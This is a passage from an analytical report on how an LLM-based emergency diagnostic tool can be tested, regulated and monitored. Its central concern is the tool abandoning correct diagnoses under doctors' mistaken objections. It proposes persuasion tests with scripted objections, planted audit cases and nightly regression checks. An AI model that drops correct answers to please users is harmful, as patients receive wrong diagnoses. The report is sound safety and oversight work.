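The outright bans cover readings that point to the opposite treatment. A sensor that reads high when the patient's sugar is low could lead the patient or an automatic pump to give insulin, which would lower the sugar further. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval must meet the required percentages, so a maker cannot pass with a good average from a small study. The FDA also specifies that makers compare the sensor with an accepted laboratory method.

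A limit on persuasion needs a specified test for the same reason, since GPT-4o's rates of 1.2% and 97.0% came from different tests. The maker of the emergency tool could then set a limit for each level of severity. If *H* is the largest tolerable number of serious harms a month, *n* the number of right suggestions at risk, *h* the share that doctors would heed and *s* the chance that heeding one prevents serious harm, the highest acceptable correct-to-wrong rate is

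*H* / (*n* × *h* × *s*)

For the 40 dangerous cases, *h* is 0.5 and *s* is 1. If the hospital will tolerate one serious harm every five months, *H* is 0.2 and the limit is 1%. The other limits in this table are invented to show the structure.

| Harm from a missed diagnosis | Right suggestions at risk each month | Highest correct-to-wrong rate | Right suggestions lost at that rate | Lowest wrong-to-correct rate |
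|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 600 | 15% | 90 | 50% |
| Moderate | 160 | 5% | 8 | 70% |
| Severe or fatal | 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 90% |

A tool that only just met these limits would have an overall correct-to-wrong rate of 12.3%, but it would cause 0.2 serious harms a month, compared with 1 a month for a tool that failed in 5% of cases at every level of severity. A hospital that compared only the overall rates would therefore buy the tool that causes more serious harms.

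It is also hard to prove that a tool meets a strict limit. Showing that the failure rate in severe cases is below 1% requires testing about 300 of them without a failure. If the hospital tolerated only one serious harm a year, the limit would be about 0.4% and the test would need more than 700 cases. At some point, changing the design, for example by storing the first list, becomes more practical than enlarging the test.

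### The risk from a firmer tool

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a risk control creates new risks. Making the tool harder to persuade is a risk control, and its main side effect is that the tool rejects more valid corrections. In the earlier example, this change meant that 40 more patients a month kept a correct suggestion, but 100 more were left with a wrong one after a doctor had offered the right diagnosis.

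If half the doctors follow the tool, the 40 suggestions help 20 patients. Assuming the cases are equally serious, the 100 refusals cancel that gain if 20% of the doctors abandon their own correct diagnosis. In Chanda's study, physicians who had been right abandoned their answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%) when the model was wrong. At that rate, the firmer tool would help 20 patients and mislead doctors in 35 cases. Doctors who have just given a sound reason for their diagnosis may be harder to sway, but the maker would have to show that fewer than 20% abandon it before calling the change an improvement.

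This is why the table of limits also includes a minimum wrong-to-correct rate. In the argument experiment by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o would fail the limits on resistance, and GPT-5 with reasoning would fail the minimums for accepting corrections. The cases were unusually hard, so these results do not rule out either model for an ordinary emergency department.

### Laboratory interference as a precedent

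Medical laboratories have a similar problem with substances that affect a test's result but aren't what the test measures. Biotin, a vitamin in hair and nail supplements, can cause falsely high or low results in some tests for hormones and troponin. Troponin is a marker of heart damage, so the error can matter in an emergency department.

Test makers used to check for biotin interference at the blood levels a normal diet produces, below 1 ng/mL. Some people turned out to be taking doses that raised the level above 1,000 ng/mL. The FDA's *Testing for Biotin Interference in In Vitro Diagnostic Devices* (2020) now recommends testing up to 3,500 ng/mL, three times the highest level expected in patients. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, had asked for 1,200 ng/mL, according to RAPS, but the FDA kept the higher figure. The guidance also recommends using samples near the point where a doctor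 would change treatment, finding the biotin level at which interference disappears, and reporting the size of the error. The FDA warns that labeling alone may not control the risk.

Interference testing closely resembles a persuasion test. *Interference Screening in Clinical Chemistry*, from the laboratory standards organization CLSI, describes measuring samples with and without a potentially interfering substance and calculating the difference. The full guideline, EP07, is in its third edition, which CLSI's *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* lists as reaffirmed in October 2022.

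The emergency tool's maker could copy the margin as well as the method. If doctors in the department object up to three times in a conversation, the test should include up to nine objections. It should also include patients for whom two diagnoses are almost equally likely, since slight pressure can reverse their ranking. The maker can then report how many objections the tool withstands before it first changes its answer.

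Laboratory experience also suggests that a flat percentage limit does not suit every test. In *Optimization of icterus interference thresholds for 45 parameters on the Atellica analyzers*, Leleu, Denimal and Duvillard (2026) added bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, to blood samples. They compared the manufacturer's limit, which treated any error above 10% as significant, with separate limits for each test based on how much each substance naturally varies in people. The two approaches gave different cut-offs for 13 of the 45 tests.

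Calcium varies very little, so its specific limit was 2.3%. The flat 10% limit allowed laboratories to report calcium results at bilirubin levels where the error was already 4.6%. Lactate varies much more, so its specific limit was 36.2%, and the flat limit would have made laboratories flag lactate results that were still good enough to use. *Cross-interference of hemolysis, icterus and lipemia* (2026) describes the 10% figure as arbitrary but common in manufacturers' documents.

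Hospitals often accept such limits without checking them. According to *European survey on preanalytical sample handling* (2019), most laboratories that used specific cut-offs for damaged blood cells took them from the manufacturer, and nearly two thirds did not verify them. A hospital would make the same mistake if it accepted a supplier's figure for how often a model changes correct answers to wrong ones without testing the model on its own cases.

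The analogy has limits. Bilirubin carries no information about a patient's calcium, so less interference is always better in a calcium test, but a doctor's objection may contain a fact the tool needs. The strength of an argument also has no unit, so "three times the expected level" can't be made precise. CLSI concedes that no practical strategy can identify every interfering substance, and a maker likewise can't list every argument in advance.

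### The safety case and its weakest link

The limits set a definite target for the safety case. Its top claim, that the tool is acceptably safe for its stated use, depends on four narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance: mistaken opinions displace right diagnoses no more often than the limit for each severity | Persuasion test on the department's notes, judged by the upper end of the confidence interval | Too few dangerous cases, or objections milder than the doctors' own |
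| Correctability: the tool accepts valid corrections at or above each minimum | The same test, with matched valid corrections | Too few natural errors to correct |
| Oversight: people catch enough of the remaining errors | A study of doctors using the tool that includes errors they introduced themselves, and records of blinded reviews | Results only for errors that conflict with the doctor's view |
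| Monitoring: the hospital would notice if any of this changed | Records from use and repeated tests after updates | Doctors don't report a tool that agreed with them |

The harm calculation connects these claims to the top claim by showing that a tool within the limits would cause a tolerable number of serious harms. Each assumption in the calculation needs a source and a range, and a reviewer should be able to change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

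Oversight by doctors is the weakest safeguard. Its failure rate shouldn't be multiplied by the tool's, as an engineer might do with two independent safety valves, because a doctor who led the tool into an error is likely to miss it. Suppose the tool gives up 5% of its correct diagnoses under pressure from doctors, and a study finds that doctors miss 35% of a tool's errors. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 1.75% of diagnoses become errors that get through, but the true figure could be close to 5%.

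Oversight also can't make up for poor resistance. At a 31% rate, the example has 6.2 serious harms a month. Cutting that to 0.2 would mean catching about 97% of them, far more than the 65% that Chanda's physicians caught when their initial judgment was right. It is safer to assume in the case that the treating doctor catches none of the errors that began as the doctor's own opinion, and to count only checks by people who have not seen that opinion.

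### Software, usability and machine learning standards

IEC 62304, a standard for developing and maintaining medical software, requires the maker to define what the software must do, test it, control changes and resolve problems, with more rigor where a failure could do more harm. The current text is the 2006 edition with a 2015 amendment. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reported in July 2026 that the draft second edition had drawn almost 1,500 comments and that the final version might not appear until 2029.

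A maker may consider controls outside the software when deciding how much rigor is necessary. It might argue that the doctor's review is such a control, so a lower safety class is enough. That argument is weaker when the doctor persuades the tool to change its answer, because the doctor is then the source of the error. The standard's scope, as published by the International Electrotechnical Commission, also excludes validation and final release, even for a device made entirely of software. A maker could therefore comply fully with the standard and still not know how often its tool abandons a correct diagnosis.

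IEC 62366-1 covers usability, and its current version combines the 2015 edition with a 2020 amendment (IEC, 2020). It requires manufacturers to study how people use a device and reduce the risks from correct use and use errors. According to its abstract (IEC, 2015), the process can identify risks from abnormal use but does not assess or reduce them. A doctor who honestly types a mistaken opinion is using the tool normally, so a usability study should include that case. Inventing a guideline to get a desired answer probably falls outside the standard's main process. ISO 14971 still covers that behavior if it is readily predictable, because foreseeable misuse can be intentional.

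The ISO guidance refers makers to N88, a set of principles for good machine learning practice from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. The principles include keeping training and test data separate, testing under clinically relevant conditions and assessing the performance of the person and the AI together. They fit the emergency tool well, since a doctor's opinion in the note is a clinically relevant condition, but they do not set a pass mark.

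| Area and current text | What the maker has to show | Nearest evidence for the emergency tool | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management: ISO 14971:2019 | Identified hazards, its own criteria for acceptable risk, and controls that work | Harm calculation and limits by severity | The acceptable level of risk |
| Software life cycle: IEC 62304:2006 with 2015 amendment | Controlled development, testing, changes and problem handling | Records of the model version, instructions and tests | Whether the finished tool is clinically valid |
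| Usability: IEC 62366-1:2015 with 2020 amendment | Intended users can use it safely | Study of doctors who disagree with the tool | Deliberate manipulation |
| Laboratory interference: CLSI EP07, third edition | The size of the error that a substance causes | Persuasion test with and without an opinion | No counterpart to a valid correction |
| Good machine learning practice: IMDRF N88 | Separate test data, relevant conditions, performance with users | Unseen notes and a trial with doctors | No numerical limits |
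| Clinical evidence: depends on the regime and device class | The device performs as claimed in its intended patients | Study in the emergency department | How much evidence a regulator will accept |

Laboratory interference testing is the closest match for a persuasion test, and the glucose monitor rule is the best model for setting limits. Neither applies to language models, so any maker who borrows from them does so voluntarily.

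### What authorized AI devices have shown in practice

Many authorized AI devices have less evidence behind them than the standards might suggest. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. They could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay (2026), and only three to an evaluation of outcomes that matter to patients. This kind of search misses studies that nobody registered or that don't name the product. Outcome trials are also a demanding standard for a program that measures something on a scan, and 78% of the devices were for radiology.

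Even studies of basic clinical performance are often missing. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports on an analysis of 903 devices, of which 505 (55.9%) had such studies available at the time of clearance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), a review citing the same analysis, adds that 24% of the devices had no clinical performance study. Only 8% of the investigations were prospective, and 2% were randomized trials.

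This is partly because the most common US route to market requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already sold. If nobody tested the older device well, the newer one can reach the market with the same gap in testing.

AI-enabled medical devices with missing clinical evidence tend to have more recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recall events, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, according to AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Ren and Caiani (2026) also found more recalls among devices with missing information on clinical studies in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled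 Medical Devices*. They estimated that incorrect use raised the hazard of recall about threefold, but the interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with no increase.

These are associations, and they may arise because careless companies both skip studies and make faulty products. Recalls are also a poor measure of how easily people can persuade a model to change its answer, because a company recalls a device only after someone notices a fault.

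Few authorized devices are directly comparable. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that in 2025 Prof. Valmed became the first language model to receive a European CE mark as a class IIb device. The system supports clinical decisions by searching a curated database of guidelines and literature.

Regulators have authorized many AI devices on less evidence than a hospital is now asking for. A supplier may reasonably cite this when objecting to a large outcome trial before any use. It is a weak argument against a persuasion test, which costs far less and addresses a hazard that most of those devices don't have.

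## Testing in care, controlling updates and monitoring

A hospital can introduce the tool in stages to learn safely what the department's own doctors will type and what they will do with the reply, which scripted objections to old notes can't show. The tool first runs silently beside normal care, then a few supervised doctors use it, and then a controlled trial compares care with and without it before the hospital releases it widely. The FDA's August paper on generative AI suggests several of these steps, along with tests that use actors as patients. According to Innolitics, the paper would not require a prospective study for every device.

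### What each stage can show about persuasion

During silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, the device works in the live workflow without affecting care, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The emergency tool would read each note and store its list where no doctor sees it. The software could also send each note a second time with the doctor's opinion removed, to measure how much that opinion changes the list. With the invented figures used earlier, one month would include about 800 notes in which a mistaken opinion could displace a correct suggestion. Clinicians would have to identify those notes from what later happened to the patients. Silent running can't test how the tool handles replies, because doctors can't argue with a list they can't see.

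A supervised pilot is the first chance to see how doctors really object to the tool's answers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot at a European university hospital, where 28 physicians held 482 conversations with an assistant built into the patient record, mostly to summarize records, find information and draft notes. If doctors disputed a correct diagnosis in 5% of such conversations, a pilot of this size would produce about 24 disputes. That would be enough to collect the phrases doctors really use and add them to the test scripts, but too few to estimate the tool's correct-to-wrong rate, which could be as high as 12% even if the tool kept its answer all 24 times. Doctors in a pilot also know they are being watched, so they may argue less stubbornly than they would on a busy night.

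A controlled trial can show whether patients do better with the tool. It can measure persuasion only if the software logs the first list, every objection, the later lists and the final diagnosis. The trial could also compare two versions of the tool, one that keeps its first list on the screen and one that doesn't. It should assign doctors rather than patients to each version, because a doctor who gets used to one version will probably carry the habit to the next patient.

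Releasing a tool widely brings enough consultations to expose rare failures, but by then there is no comparison group and users give less feedback. After Yuksel's pilot, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, and the volume of feedback fell. Releasing the tool one department at a time keeps a comparison group for a while and limits how many patients a bad version can affect.

### AI Consult in Kenya

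Some of the most informative studies of a language model in real care come from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered about 40,000 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. These gains depended on fitting the tool into the officers' workflow and actively encouraging them to use it, so a clinic that only switches on a similar tool shouldn't expect the same result.

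*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomized trial in 16 Penda clinics. The researchers assigned 103 officers to work with or without a version of AI Consult built on GPT-4o and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned escalation of care and death. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

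The group with the tool had slightly more failures in the raw figures, so the "23% decrease" reported in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) appears only after adjustment. This reversal is plausible because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and only 90 with it.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The correct-to-wrong rate is a much more practical outcome for a trial of the emergency tool, because a few hundred disputed diagnoses are enough to give a useful estimate of it.

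In the Kenyan trial, a panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for both. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

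The panel also examined the advice behind 1,000 red signals and rated 42 pieces unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of these decisions justified. It had rated 918 pieces of advice at least mostly safe, so most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to act fully on sound advice.

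The trial's outcomes do not include how far officers influenced the model, although officers had ample opportunity to influence it. The model read everything they entered except details that identified the patient. If an officer's mistaken diagnosis swayed the model, it would probably show a green signal instead of a red one, and the safety review would miss the error because it covered only red signals. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes and outputs from 2,000 visits within a year of publication. Other researchers could then delete the officer's diagnosis from each note, run the model again and count how many signals change.

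The same question about who influenced whom arises in an earlier review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, in which physicians examined 1,469 records from a tool that 16 Kenyan clinics used in 2024. They found actively harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), and in 67 of these the advice appeared in the final documentation. In 118 other cases, the final version fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first note. Checking the first notes for the harmful advice in the 67 records would show whether the clinician had followed the tool or the tool had repeated the clinician's idea.

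### When the underlying model changes

A trial result applies to the version of the model that the researchers tested. Under US device rules, regulators likewise evaluate a product at one point in time and expect it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. That expectation is poorly suited to a product built on another company's language model, because the model's developer can adjust, replace or withdraw it, and the product's maker can change the instructions, the literature search or the safety filters. Larger and more accurate models are not reliably harder to persuade, so the maker has to repeat the persuasion test on every new version, even one that scores higher on medical exams.

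Developers may also change a model without telling the maker. Innolitics proposes rerunning a fixed test every night to catch this. The test would have to include objections, because a model can become easier to persuade while its first answers stay just as accurate. Suppose the emergency tool's correct-to-wrong rate is normally 2%. Each night the maker disputes 100 right answers, and six or more changes to a wrong answer set off an alarm. False alarms then occur about once every 65 nights. If the rate rises to 10%, the alarm goes off on 94% of nights, but if it rises to 5%, on only 38%.

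It is safer to fix the model version so that it changes only when the maker agrees. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate this with the developer, along with advance notice of changes. The notice period has to be longer than the persuasion test, or the maker may have to choose between an untested model and no product. The hospital in Yuksel's study ran an open model, Qwen3-235B, on its own computers. A hospital that does this controls the version, but it can use only open models.

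### How many cases a new version needs

Suppose the old version's true correct-to-wrong rate is 2% and the new version's is 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent cases per version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.05 − 0.02)²

The 1.96 comes from the accepted chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the accepted chance of missing a real difference. The result is about 585 cases per version, and a slightly more exact formula gives 588, so 590 is a sensible target. With only 100 cases per version, the maker would expect two failures from one version and five from the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

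Only cases the tool answers correctly at first count towards the 590. If its initial accuracy is 80%, the maker needs about 740 notes. Repeated runs of the same notes don't count as extra cases.

Before releasing an update, the maker should also show that the correct-to-wrong rate has not risen by more than a set margin. If the margin is three percentage points and the true rate is 2% for both versions, testing about 340 cases per version gives an 80% chance of showing this. A three-point margin would be far too wide for diagnoses like dissection, which need their own test cases and a stricter limit.

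### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency authorize specified changes in advance. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

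In the previous version of the guidance, the FDA (2024) recommended a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The maker sets the acceptance criteria in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original prevents gradual decline. If each update could be three percentage points worse than the last, four updates could raise the correct-to-wrong rate from 2% to 14% without any failing the test.

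The guidance lists several changes that may be suitable, including retraining on new data, new sources of input and use in a particular group of patients. Replacing the whole language model is a bigger change, and the FDA has not decided how to treat it. According to Arnold & Porter, the August paper mentions these plans as one possible way to manage changes to generative AI devices and asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model.

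UpDoc, the diabetes product, is a precedent for a product that contains a language model. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that UpDoc's maker applied to establish a plan along with the new device, and the FDA's clearance letter covers both. UpDoc is an easier case than the emergency tool because a fixed protocol determines its recommendations.

A plan for the emergency tool would have a better chance of approval if it named the replacement model instead of asking for permission to use any future model. The plan might contain these entries.

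| Part of the plan | Entry for the emergency tool |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Replace the current model with a named successor; keep the same intended use, users and patients |
| Test data | Unseen notes from several hospitals, with at least 590 right first answers per version, extra dangerous cases and enough wrong first answers to test corrections |
| Acceptance criteria | Correct-to-wrong and wrong-to-correct rates within the limits for each severity, and within a set margin of both the original and the most recent version |
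| Introduction | Silent running, then one department, then the others; notice to users; the old version ready to restore |
| If the new version fails | Keep the old version, or apply to the FDA for a new review |
| Benefits and risks | The new model may diagnose better but be easier to persuade or harder to correct; the entry states which test covers each risk |

A maker that released a model after it failed these criteria would depart from the plan. The FDA says such departures would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded, which are legal grounds for seizure or an injunction. Products exempt from device regulation have no such plan, but a hospital can write the same terms into its contract.

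### What to monitor in routine use

The software can easily count how often the model changes its answer after an objection. A rise in that count may mean the model has become easier to persuade, or that doctors are offering better corrections. To tell which, the hospital needs to know whether the original or the changed answer was correct.

Suppose doctors dispute the tool's first answer in 600 of 10,000 consultations in a month. The tool changes its answer in 120 of these cases and keeps it in 480. Clinicians who have not seen the exchanges review all 120 changed answers and a random 120 of the 480 unchanged ones.

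| Final diagnosis | Tool changed its answer: 120 reviewed | Tool kept its answer: 120 of 480 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's first answer was right | 34 | 96 |
| The doctor was right | 66 | 14 |
| Neither was right | 20 | 10 |

The changed answer was right in 66 of 120 cases (55%), but calculating the correct-to-wrong and wrong-to-correct rates also requires the cases where the tool kept its answer. Reviewers saw a quarter of those, so the counts for those cases are multiplied by four. The correct-to-wrong rate is then 34/(34 + 384), or about 8%, and the wrong-to-correct rate is 66/(66 + 56), or about 54%. At ten minutes each, the 240 reviews would take 40 hours a month. A smaller hospital could review fewer cases and combine results from several months.

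The final diagnosis is sometimes missing or wrong, especially when a doctor sends a patient home without a scan. In the Kenyan trial, research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The hospital could do the same for patients whose diagnoses were disputed and check whether they came back.

These reviews still miss opinions that influenced the tool before it gave its first answer, because the doctor then has nothing to dispute. The software should therefore continue the silent comparison of answers with and without the opinion on a random sample of notes.

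The hospital can plant audit cases by sending invented patients with known diagnoses through the same software as real ones, then responding to the tool's answers with scripted objections. The hospital gets the results the same day. The cases must stay out of the live patient record so that nobody orders a test or treatment for them, and the hospital should replace some regularly so that the maker can't adjust the tool to pass them.

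The hospital should look for incidents by starting with patient outcomes, because doctors are unlikely to report a tool that agreed with them. When a patient returns with a serious condition, someone should check whether the tool's first list included that condition and, if so, what happened to it in later answers. The log also has to record which version and features each doctor actually had. In the Kenyan trial, for example, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult.

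The hospital should decide before launch what would make it pause the tool. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 participants and could recommend suspending the trial. For the emergency tool, the invented limit for severe or fatal cases is 0.4 lost diagnoses a month. If the hospital pauses the tool whenever it confirms two in one month, it would pause a tool exactly at the limit in about 6% of months, and a tool that loses two a month on average in about 59%. Waiting for three would reduce these figures to under 1% and about 32%.

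These calculations assume that the hospital finds every lost diagnosis, which it won't, so the stricter rule of two is the better choice. During a pause, the hospital could turn off replies but still give doctors the first list, or restore the previous version, as long as the failures did not come from opinions in the notes.

### Who is responsible for what

The FDA's August paper makes the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, Covington reports. The paper also suggests a voluntary file through which model developers could give the agency confidential information. According to Innolitics, this might include known failures in health care, commitments to announce updates and the availability of audit logs. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that the device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical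 Trials, 2026). Because the file would be voluntary, the manufacturer should put the commitments it needs into its contract with the developer.

Responsibility for monitoring is less settled. *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Malek) describes a September 2025 request for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use. Almost a year later, the August paper still raised the question of how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians and health care institutions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out a gap in the existing quality rules. Design changes trigger new checks after release, but a generative AI product's performance may drift without any distinct change.

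Each task should go to whoever has the information and control needed to do it. The maker can compare failures across hospitals, for example, but only the hospital can find out what happened to its patients.

| Task | Model developer | Product maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Announces changes and withdrawals early; keeps the old version available during testing | Fixes the version and runs the nightly test | Records which version each doctor used |
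| Persuasion testing | Shares known weaknesses | Tests every version of the finished product | Repeats a smaller test on its own notes |
| Release | Supports a return to the old version | Supplies the staged plan | Supervises the pilot and decides when to extend it |
| Monitoring | Provides the logs it holds | Compares disputes and failures across hospitals | Follows up patients and arranges blinded reviews |
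| Stopping | Warns makers about dangerous faults | Withdraws a faulty version everywhere | Turns off replies or the whole tool |

In England, the two NHS safety standards already divide the safety case between maker and hospital in much this way. A hospital that lets its doctors use a general-purpose chatbot for diagnosis also takes on the maker's tasks, including running a new persuasion test whenever the model changes. The hospital may not be able to stop the developer from changing the model.
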